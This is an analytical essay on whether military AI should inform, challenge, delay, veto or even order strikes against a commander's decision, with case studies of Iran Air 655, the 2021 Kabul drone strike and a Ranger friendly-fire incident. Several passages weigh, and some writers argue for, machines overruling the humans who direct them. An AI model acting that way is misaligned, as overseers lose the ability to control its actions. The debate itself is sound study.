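# Should AI be allowed to overrule human judgement in war?

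## The question and the positions on it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack them. The people who work with these systems make mistakes, some of which kill civilians or soldiers on their own side. If software can detect such a mistake before anyone fires, the question is what power it should have to intervene. One view is that humans must make the decisions to kill, even if some errors result. Another is that a machine should question commanders' decisions when they are wrong, and perhaps stop or replace them. The dispute draws on the ethics of war, the psychology of people who work with automated systems, and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

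Santoro (2026), in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a typical strike decision. Intelligence has linked a reported threat to a white van, and analysts know little else. A white van then appears, which may carry fighters or explosives or may be harmless. The people watching it can consider how it moves, at what hour, how close it comes to known threats, and whether its behaviour departs from local habit. Each of these cues is weak, and the commander has to decide whether to fire.

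A machine could assist with this decision at several points. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for the US research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on an analysis of several thousand real incidents and proposed checks that existing techniques could perform. Software could detect that a civilian vehicle has taken the place of the van that the drone was following. It could compare new images with those used to estimate civilian harm, and find cars that have since parked nearby. It could also warn of passers-by who walk into the target area while the crew is focused on the van, or detect a red cross that the crew missed. However, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military seeking to field equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

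All of these checks end in an alert. The dispute starts when the alert appears and the commander still wants to fire.

### How a strike decision runs

A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff work out which weapons or other means suit them; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, so a decision to use force can originate long before anyone fires.

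The van is not on any list that staff drew up last week. For such targets, the joint targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) has a quicker sequence within the execution phase, which officers call dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Someone finds the van in a video feed or an intercept. Fixing it means establishing where and what it is, and Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), places positive identification in this step. The crew then tracks the van to avoid losing it. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check for restrictions and obtain approval. The crew attacks, and someone checks what the weapon hit.

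The no-strike list is a register of places and objects that forces may not attack. According to a reservation to the NATO doctrine, entries can be added for policy as well as legal reasons, so attacking a listed building is not always illegal. A machine that enforced the list would therefore enforce political choices as well as the law.

The two routes allow very different amounts of time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula says that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take over 45 days, because the rules for some strikes required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. A further machine check would add almost nothing to that time, but if the target is a moving van, the delay may let it escape.

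IHL sets three limits that matter at the moment of approval. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. (Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch describes these two rules in much the same way in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.) Precautions require attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski think the debate on military AI has neglected this last duty. The duty gives a commander a reason to run a software check wherever feasible, but it doesn't settle whether the commander must obey the result.

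Two kinds of error can follow. A wrongful strike is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, such as a van carrying a family or the commander's own troops. A missed threat is a lawful target that the force did not recognise or did not attack, such as a van that carried a bomb and drove on. "Wrongful strike" is narrower than "unlawful attack", because a strike on a van full of fighters in a crowded market may break the rule of proportionality even though the van was a lawful target. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A force that fires at every white van misses no van bomb but commits many wrongful strikes, and a force that never fires does the reverse. Santoro observes that no system, human or algorithmic, can remove both risks at once.

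### Advisers and weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a human to decide on. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early ones ran on elaborate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data and can pick out vehicles or soldiers in live sensor feeds, combine images with intercepted messages, and rank the options open to a commander. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In the case of the van, a decision-support system would put the vehicle at the top of a list and a person would choose whether to fire, while an autonomous weapon circling over the road, whose target profile matched the van, would attack by itself.

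Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says in Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. He gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun whose operator can switch on an algorithm that shoots down incoming missiles when there are too many for a person to handle. Some definitions even include landmines. Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed definition as a serious gap in current US policy in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

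Blanchard and Bruun find two differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons that bear on error. First, autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can shape the choice of target much earlier. Second, an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a van can kill at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills only if a human acts on the output. That human is a safeguard if they have the time and information to disagree. Otherwise they become what Blanchard and Bruun call a passive approver, and the system works much like an autonomous weapon. Critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude, a language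 model from the company Anthropic, in the Iran war through a platform named the Maven Smart System. It considers the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation more urgent than autonomy itself.

### Degrees of machine correction

A machine can have different degrees of power to act when its assessment conflicts with a commander's. The table sets out five, from weakest to strongest, for the case of the white van. Here, an override means that one party's decision replaces another's.

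| Degree | What the machine does | What the commander can still do | Does the machine override the human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows that a second car has stopped beside the van | Fire or hold | No |
| Challenging | Warns that this is not the van the drone followed earlier, and asks for confirmation | Fire after answering | No |
| Delaying | Holds the weapon for two minutes while it compares newer images | Fire when the hold ends, or sooner if the design lets the commander cancel it | Yes, if the commander cannot cancel the hold |
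| Vetoing | Blocks the launch | Hold, or seek another way to act | Yes |
| Ordering a strike | Orders an attack on the van after the commander has refused one | Nothing, unless someone has kept the power to stop it | Yes |

A "machine veto" is a machine's power to stop or delay a strike that a human has ordered, without the power to order one. The term covers a hold that the commander cannot lift as well as an outright block, because a commander who orders a strike now and gets it two minutes later has lost part of the decision, and has lost all of it if the target drives off in the meantime. A required check is milder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software company Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework makes operators consult a chosen set of data sources for schools, hospitals or housing near a target. The operators lose some time but still make the decision, so this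 is a challenge with a short delay. The check will miss a school that none of the sources lists.

The two strongest degrees of overruling carry opposite risks. A machine that can only veto strikes can prevent a wrongful one when the human errs, but it will miss threats when it errs itself. A machine that can order a strike against the commander's judgement may catch a threat the commander missed, but when it errs it kills people whom a human had decided to spare. An argument for the veto may therefore fail to justify letting a machine order strikes.

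A machine overrides a human only when the human has made a decision about a target and the machine's different decision takes effect. An autonomous weapon can therefore choose a target without overriding anyone. For example, a captain who switches on a Phalanx gun delegates the choice of which missile to shoot at, so the gun's choice does not replace one the captain made.

Military vocabulary mostly describes humans correcting machines rather than machines overruling humans. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* explains the usual terms. With a human "in the loop", the system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts without authorisation but a supervisor can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of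 the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise includes weapons "designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system" in its definition of autonomous weapons. None of these terms describes a machine that supervises a human decision and can halt it.

### Three positions

The first position is that judgement in war should remain wholly human. Its best-known arguments concern what machines do badly. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) holds that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot read the subtle signs of human intention, and that their opacity would make it hard to hold operators or developers to account. Better machines could in principle answer the objection about accuracy, but other arguments do not depend on it. Heller (2023), himself a critic of this camp, reports the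 claim that a decision to use lethal force requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice, which no machine can do. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that there are limits on how far a society should turn collective killing into a system, because systematic violence has marked some of the most destructive episodes of modern history.

Most of these objections concern machines that start an attack. A machine that could only stop attacks would never select a civilian to kill, so the objection about misreading people is much weaker in that case, though the objection about responsibility may still apply. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, goes further than most and opposes relying on AI even to help identify and select targets. Of these views, hers is the closest to an absolute objection. Anyone who holds it has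 to accept some wrongful strikes that a machine would have stopped.

The second position is that humans should make the decisions, with AI used to challenge their judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former leader of a US Ranger platoon that fired on the wrong location in 2009, wants humans to keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. But he thinks AI "flagging contradictions" that day might have changed the outcome. Johnson, in an essay for the European Leadership Network, wants human operators to oversee and approve any decision an AI system makes. He fears what he calls the "AI commander", a machine that becomes a strategic actor in war because people have automated the steps around it.

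This middle position also has a difficulty. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* illustrates it with a 2016 game of Go, in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Simpson argues that machine advice is most valuable when it is surprising, but a surprised commander must then decide whether to trust it, and conventional military wisdom will support rejecting it. A commander gains nothing from surprising advice if they always reject it, but always accepting it effectively hands the decision to the machine. Schneider, introducing the interview with Horowitz, considers generals who trust their dashboards too much a greater danger than killer drones.

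The third position allows the machine to overrule the human. The argument for it is that if a machine makes fewer lethal errors than a frightened or exhausted person, more people will die when the person prevails. Johnson describes a school of writers who expect automation to make war more precise and humane, and to make up for human weakness in combat. A cautious member of that school could give the machine only a veto, while a bolder one would let it order strikes. The comparison between humans and machines is disputed. Heller charges critics of autonomous weapons with imagining an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Bo (2025) replies that the "Humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) comparison is flawed from the start.

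Hardly anyone here holds the third position outright, and several who seem to hold it are defending something else. Wood and colleagues cite a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions, but a commander who defers has still chosen to do so. Santoro rejects last-minute human overrides of the machine, but that is different from letting the machine overrule a human's decision. In his scheme, people set the balance between missed threats and civilian harm when they design the system, and operators then watch for signs that it is failing.

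The other camps also hold mixed views. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre that warns against reducing proportionality to arithmetic, accepts that decision-support tools can in some cases help prevent violations of IHL. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole process of an attack instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. His view of where human judgement belongs is close to Santoro's, and neither of them calls for machines to take command.

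## Human error in combat and what it means to accept it

All three positions start from the fact that people in combat make mistakes. But saying that we must accept some human error can mean that a particular soldier deserves no punishment, that a certain number of wrongful strikes is tolerable, or that keeping humans in charge of the decision justifies the deaths those strikes cause. How reasonable each claim is depends on what causes the errors and whether anyone could remove those causes.

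### Why people err

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, collects decades of psychological research on how people judge threats. He uses it to argue against the ideal soldier assumed by critics of autonomous weapons, so he has a reason to pick studies in which people do badly, but the studies are still hard to dismiss.

Some errors begin with perception. In experiments by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, students had to identify quickly whether a man in a picture held a gun or something harmless. Students holding a gun themselves saw more guns than students holding a ball. Test subjects also often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger when looking at faces. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed participants brief glimpses of Black and white men with guns, phones, cans or wallets. The participants mistakenly shot Black men far more often.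 They could tell guns from other objects equally well in both groups, but they needed less certainty before firing at a Black man. US military cadets also falsely identified weapons more often after seeing faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

Bias also affects how people weigh evidence. Operators of the Patriot air defence system watched aircraft make a series of moves, some typical of a friend and some of an enemy. A misleading clue had more effect when it came early, because the operators interpreted later moves in light of it, an effect known as anchoring. Base-rate bias means ignoring how common something is. Heller illustrates it with a RAND Corporation scenario in which a commander is hunting three enemy officials in a white Jeep with a black roof. He finds such a Jeep and destroys it without considering that most cars in the area match the description, and the people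 inside are civilians. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to give it too much weight. Bruce Perrin and colleagues found all of these biases in naval air-defence officers who worked through six 18-minute simulations. Experienced officers were as prone to them as trainees.

Fatigue and stress make human judgement worse. On a task that combined decisions with short-term memory, performance fell by 25% for each day without sleep. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Doing 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Anxious police officers got almost 20% of their decisions to shoot wrong, nearly double the rate for calm officers. When Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through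 a simulated ordeal of sleeplessness, extreme weather and verbal abuse, their mental performance fell more than it would have from alcohol or sedatives.

Anger and group pressure also cause errors. Angry soldiers take in less new information and cling more to what they already prefer. Some also kick and hit non-combatants, which is misconduct rather than error. Groups tend to seek agreement even when members have private doubts. This tendency is strongest in groups that, like most platoons and ships' crews, are close-knit, have a strong leader, face an outside threat and are short of time.

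Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks and simulations, which show that each weakness exists but not how often it kills anyone in a war. Most of the studies count people who fired when they should have held back, and rarely those who missed a real threat. Heller's catalogue also deals mainly with mental weaknesses. A soldier can reason well from a wrong report or a badly designed display and still kill the wrong people, and real incidents usually involve both poor reasoning and poor information.

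### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board, who came from six nations. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), had tapes from the ship's combat system, Aegis, that let him reconstruct the event second by second.

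The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The *Vincennes* was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The flight left 27 minutes late, so its departure did not match the civilian timetable. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings.

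About three minutes after take-off, a crew member queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code. A code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s came back once, but the airliner had not sent it. The crew member had pointed the query at the area around the airfield, and the equipment followed the aircraft only if someone adjusted it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have let the equipment pick up a reply from a military plane on the ground. The air-defence team treated the contact as an F-14 from then on. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

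The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, his air-defence adviser asked him to engage, but Rogers held off because he had no electronic emissions to confirm that it was a fighter. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the petty officer's console and the one directly in front of the adviser would both have displayed the climb, but the adviser did not look at his and passed the descent on to Rogers as fact. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show live altitude. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report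 of a descent.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist who studied the crew proposed that its members had experienced "scenario fulfillment," in which a person who is certain of an attack rejects data that does not fit it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds a cause unrelated to stress. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and the crew answered that 4474 was descending. That was true, but the computer had given this number to a US Navy jet and assigned the airliner another. The two explanations are compatible, since the reused number explains the misleading answer to the captain and scenario fulfillment would explain why a man kept shouting that an aircraft was diving when his console showed it climbing.

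The false report of a descent may or may not have led Rogers to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because a hostile aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Crist's view has some support, because Rogers had already refused once to fire without confirmation, and the reported descent looked like confirmation. This also counts against a reading that Heller cites, in which Rogers's belief that the aircraft was hostile kept him from considering the alternative. There is better evidence of this for the petty officer and the adviser.

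Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data was accurate. He also recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Both points can be right, because the radar measured the altitude correctly but the designers put the number where the captain was not looking. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture and did not transmit his assessment.

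### The Kabul strike

Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision, but US forces in Kabul watched their target for eight hours before they killed ten civilians.

The strike took place on 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. In a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence over 36 hours about coming attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. He said some of the reports conflicted, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 on the morning of the strike, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that McKenzie's forces had linked to ISIS-K planners. Two men got out, collected a bag from a third and drove away.

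Drones followed the car around the city. It stopped at a building that housed an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International, where the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with items that analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit it.

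The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest of whom, Hayat, was two years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The strike team believed that the yard held only two adult men. When they reviewed the footage after reports of civilian deaths, they noticed partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that evidence of children was there two minutes before the launch. The team also took a large fireball as a sign that the car had carried a bomb, but it most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

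Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for a further inquiry. The public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The full report is classified, so it is hard for outsiders to check his conclusions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an example Said gave of the bias. The bomber of 26 August had used a computer bag, so when analysts saw one change hands on the 29th, it seemed sinister. The white Corolla, like RAND's Jeep, was weak evidence unless such cars were rare in Kabul.

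McKenzie said the intelligence on this car was wrong, but Said thought the intelligence was probably right and people had wrongly matched it to what they saw. Militants fired rockets from the suspect compound the next day, which gives his view some support. If he is right, better sensors alone would not have prevented the strike, because the team linked accurate reports to the wrong car.

Eight hours of surveillance did not prevent the mistake either. McKenzie insisted that nobody had rushed the strike, but he also said that his forces had no chance to learn the ordinary pattern of life around the target. Following the suspect for that long gave the team many more ambiguous acts to fit to their theory, but an hour spent finding out who lived in the yard might have undermined it.

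### Ramos's firefight

The incident Ramos describes was smaller, and the information was more consistent. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a fight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. His men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

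This is Ramos's own account, written seventeen years later, and there are no recordings to check it against, as there are for the *Vincennes*. If it is accurate, he ignored no warning, because all his sources agreed. But agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. The intercepts could have been right that an enemy was near without showing where, and they would have led anyone who heard them to expect an enemy on the ridge. If the gunners knew what the snipers had reported, they were not an independent source. The same doubt applies to the *Vincennes*, where three other crew members backed the report of a descent and investigators could not tell whether they had come to believe it independently.

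### Excusing the person

IHL does not treat every attack on a civilian as a violation. Investigators ask whether the commander honestly believed the target was lawful and whether a reasonable commander could have believed it with the information available at the time. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg applied a version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway for fear of a Soviet advance that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction was necessary, given how the situation looked to him then.

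Under the modern test, a mistaken belief must be reasonable as well as honest. Given the duty of precautions, a belief is hard to call reasonable if there was time for a quick check that would have corrected it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on moral responsibility in teams of humans and machines, applies a similar standard to blame. A person is reckless if they can foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they fail to consider a probable harm. Blame also requires that the person understood the situation, could have intervened and was free to decide.

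Said called the Kabul strike "an honest mistake", as Stars and Stripes (2021) reported, and found no violation of law or criminal negligence. The Intercept (2021) was more critical, describing the evidence that can lead to such strikes as "often razor thin". Both can be true, because people can sincerely believe something on thin evidence. The dispute is about how much evidence a reasonable team should want before firing into a city yard, and Said's answer depends heavily on how dangerous the airport was that week.

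The adviser on the *Vincennes* is a harder case. Crist accepted that Rogers had decided correctly on the facts given to him, but censured the adviser for failing to verify a report that he could have seen was wrong by glancing at his own console. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and did not find the adviser culpable. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and had the censure withdrawn. But Crowe also recommended that officers in this position confirm important reports in future, such as reports that an aircraft is descending. If the check was important enough to require in future, it is difficult to argue that a trained officer could reasonably have skipped it, unless the training was at fault.

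### Keeping the cause

Excusing someone means pointing to the circumstances that misled them, such as the warnings, the exhaustion or the number on the wrong screen, so a military that excuses an error also identifies what it needs to fix. Said excused the strike team and in the same report recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how crews check for civilians. He also wanted a "red team", someone in the strike cell who would argue against the prevailing interpretation and, as he says in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, point out that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign". The Center for Civilians in Conflict also called for changes to US targeting policy, even though Said had found no negligence.

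Human error becomes a weaker excuse each time it recurs if nobody fixes its causes. By the definitions in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, an institution that knows of a cause of death and does nothing about it is closer to reckless than to unlucky. Doctors described scenario fulfilment on the *Vincennes* in 1988, and 33 years later Said found a closely related failure in Kabul. The men in the Kabul strike cell may have been blameless, but their superiors could no longer claim that this kind of error was new.

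Heller is pessimistic about reducing these errors. He cites research for the US and Canadian militaries which suggests that teaching people about biases, or telling them to take more care, achieves little. Telling them that they will have to answer for their decisions helps somewhat. The only promising way to reduce the effects of emotion is to change the setting in which people choose, but Heller objects that soldiers in combat cannot choose their setting. He is only partly right. A navy cannot choose when an aircraft will approach, but it can choose what the large screen shows, who sits beside the captain and who has the job of objecting. Adding an objector may not be enough, though. An officer on the *Vincennes* raised the possibility that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but the crew did not change its identification.

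### Tolerating a rate, and paying a price

Crowe wrote that no combat operation is flawless. This is surely right, but it doesn't establish how many errors to tolerate. An error rate is tolerable only if reducing it further would do more harm than good, for example by causing missed threats, and that depends on the available fixes. Showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing would have been a very small burden compared with the loss of 290 lives.

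The three cases don't show how often human judgement fails in combat. Each is known because it went wrong, and no one has counted the comparable decisions that went right. McKenzie made this point when he told reporters that his forces had thwarted other attacks that week and that it is "very difficult to prove the negative". He has a point, but nobody can tell from his briefing whether the process that killed the Ahmadi family was usually reliable.

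A much stronger claim is that wrongful deaths are worth accepting because human decisions preserve something of value. Someone who holds this view can concede that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still reject it. They might want to preserve conduct like that of Ramos, who immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. But other people suffer most of the harm. His wounded Rangers had at least joined the force that made the mistake, while the children in the Kabul yard had no part in it. Anyone who defends human decisions on this ground has to justify them to the people whom the mistakes will kill, and finding that a commander acted honestly doesn't provide that justification.

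### Judging machines more harshly

The honest-mistake standard developed as a way to judge people. Survey experiments have produced mixed results on whether the public would be similarly lenient toward a machine.

*AI in the Sky* covers three studies in which participants read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to go ahead with a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Among participants, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone. Those who made such judgements applied the same norms to the machines and the pilot, and over 80% said that the missile should be launched. But they distributed blame differently between humans and machines. The scenario is a deliberate choice between two bad outcomes, so it reveals less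 about how people react when a human or machine identifies the wrong target.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, using short stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted on their own. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and the difference was no larger for machines than for humans. In another survey, however, civilians blamed an autonomous weapon more than a human-operated drone, even though they rated the two actions as equally harmful and equally fair.

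Some apparent hostility to machines reflects an expectation that they will make more mistakes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people believed them to be compared with human-operated systems. Someone who opposes a weapon because they expect more wrongful strikes from it is holding machines and humans to the same standard. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also notes that most experiments have used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Together, the studies do not establish a general double standard, though a difference in blame is plausible.

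Part of such a difference would be justified. Exhaustion and fear can excuse Ramos, and lack of time can excuse Rogers. These excuses don't apply to a machine, or to engineers who had months to decide what goes on a screen. Ramos's misjudgement also affected only one ridge, while a fault in targeting software can recur in every unit that uses it, so it makes sense to demand more testing of the software than of any one officer.

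Once testing is done and repeated faults are counted, neither reason justifies demanding a lower rate of wrongful strikes from machines than from people. Suppose a crew would wrongly strike ten vans in a year and a machine would wrongly strike five, while both missed the same number of threats. Rejecting the machine because of its errors would mean accepting five more wrongful strikes a year. Someone could still defend that choice by arguing that keeping the decision with humans is worth the extra deaths, but the fact that machines make mistakes would not justify it.

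## The argument that machines should correct commanders because they err less

The choice between ten wrongly struck vans and five assumed that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the crew. Many people who want to give machines a larger part in strike decisions start from the same assumption. Written out, their argument has four steps:

1. People in combat commit wrongful strikes that someone could have prevented.
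2. In some class of decisions, machines commit fewer wrongful strikes than people, or soon will, without missing more threats.
3. Whoever can reduce wrongful deaths at an acceptable cost ought to do so.
4. Machines should therefore correct human decisions in that class.

Published versions of this argument rarely conclude that a machine should overrule a commander. Heller defends autonomous weapons as replacements for soldiers. He comes closest to that conclusion when he suggests that engineers could program a weapon to refuse any target it classifies as civilian, even if its operator orders the attack. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites his earlier argument that militaries should use AI to give the planners of an attack more information. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), blames both commanders who refuse useful AI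 and those who obey it without thinking. Since few of its apparent supporters endorse the whole argument, it has to be judged on its premises.

### How much harm comes from mistaken identity

Few people dispute that humans commit preventable wrongful strikes, but how many is much less clear. Heller cites Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and Larry Lewis, who attributed 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. They counted different things, so both could be right. By Lewis's estimate, software that identified every target perfectly would still leave half the casualties, because those had other causes.

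*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) also reports that friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. These shares are not error rates, because they leave out every occasion on which a gunner correctly held fire. The share of vehicles is also high partly because other causes destroyed only eight.

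A case from Afghanistan shows how such an error builds up. American soldiers saw a group with metal tools in an area where others had attacked US forces. The group were women and girls cutting grass with sickles. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers assumed they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns and saw the earlier attacks as a sign that the group was hostile. They killed one of the group and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

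A machine might have avoided some of these mistakes. Software that recognises weapons could have told a sickle from a rifle, and carrying a gun would not have made it more likely to identify other objects as guns. But if engineers had trained a model on pictures in which Afghan women always covered their heads, it could have made the same mistake about the headscarves and classified the grass-cutters as men.

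### Whether machines err less

Heller argues that to be acceptable, autonomous weapons need only comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers do, even if they lack common sense and compassion. He points out that most critics who argue from consequences accept this standard. He thinks machines will meet it because much of the rule of distinction depends on recognising outward signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, but one who clearly shows that he is surrendering, for example by laying down his arms and raising his hands, is protected even if the attacker suspects a trick. Heller expects sensors and software to keep improving at such tasks, and human weaknesses under stress to stay much the same.

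This is a prediction, and the figures offered for it come from tasks far removed from war. Heller cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security system that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway or turnstile and identifies the type of weapon with nearly 95% accuracy. People pass through a doorway one at a time and close to the sensor, whereas the women cutting grass were in an open field. A fighter who knows about the sensor will also try to defeat it.

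Trabucco and Heller say that to compare machines and soldiers properly, researchers would have to take one rule of IHL and list the mental tasks involved in obeying it. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations where each does better.

Trabucco and Heller give the example of a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces operate. To leave it alone for the right reasons, an attacker must recognise it as a vehicle, then as a truck, then as a civilian truck, and then recognise its load as building supplies and not ammunition. If a system got each step right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time. A soldier's errors would compound in the same way. Trabucco and Heller knew of no systematic comparison of machines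 and soldiers, and they call their own analysis "impressionistic". They conclude only that machines will eventually do better in at least some combat situations.

They also concede that current machines have trouble recognising objects in dense cities and have worse judgement than people. They propose letting a weapon attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful, which they say would essentially guarantee that it respects distinction. That seems too strong, because even if enemy tanks are unquestionably lawful targets, the weapon may mistake a tractor for a tank. The restriction would also make it miss lawful targets outside those categories, so missed threats would offset some of the reduction in wrongful strikes.

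The argument also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Two critics whom Heller quotes, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, describe the usual benchmark as "a competent and conscientious human soldier". Heller is right that real soldiers often fall short of this, but a tired crew with a bad display is too low a standard if the army could rest the crew or improve the display. The machine should have to outperform the best crew, working under the best conditions, that the army could feasibly provide.

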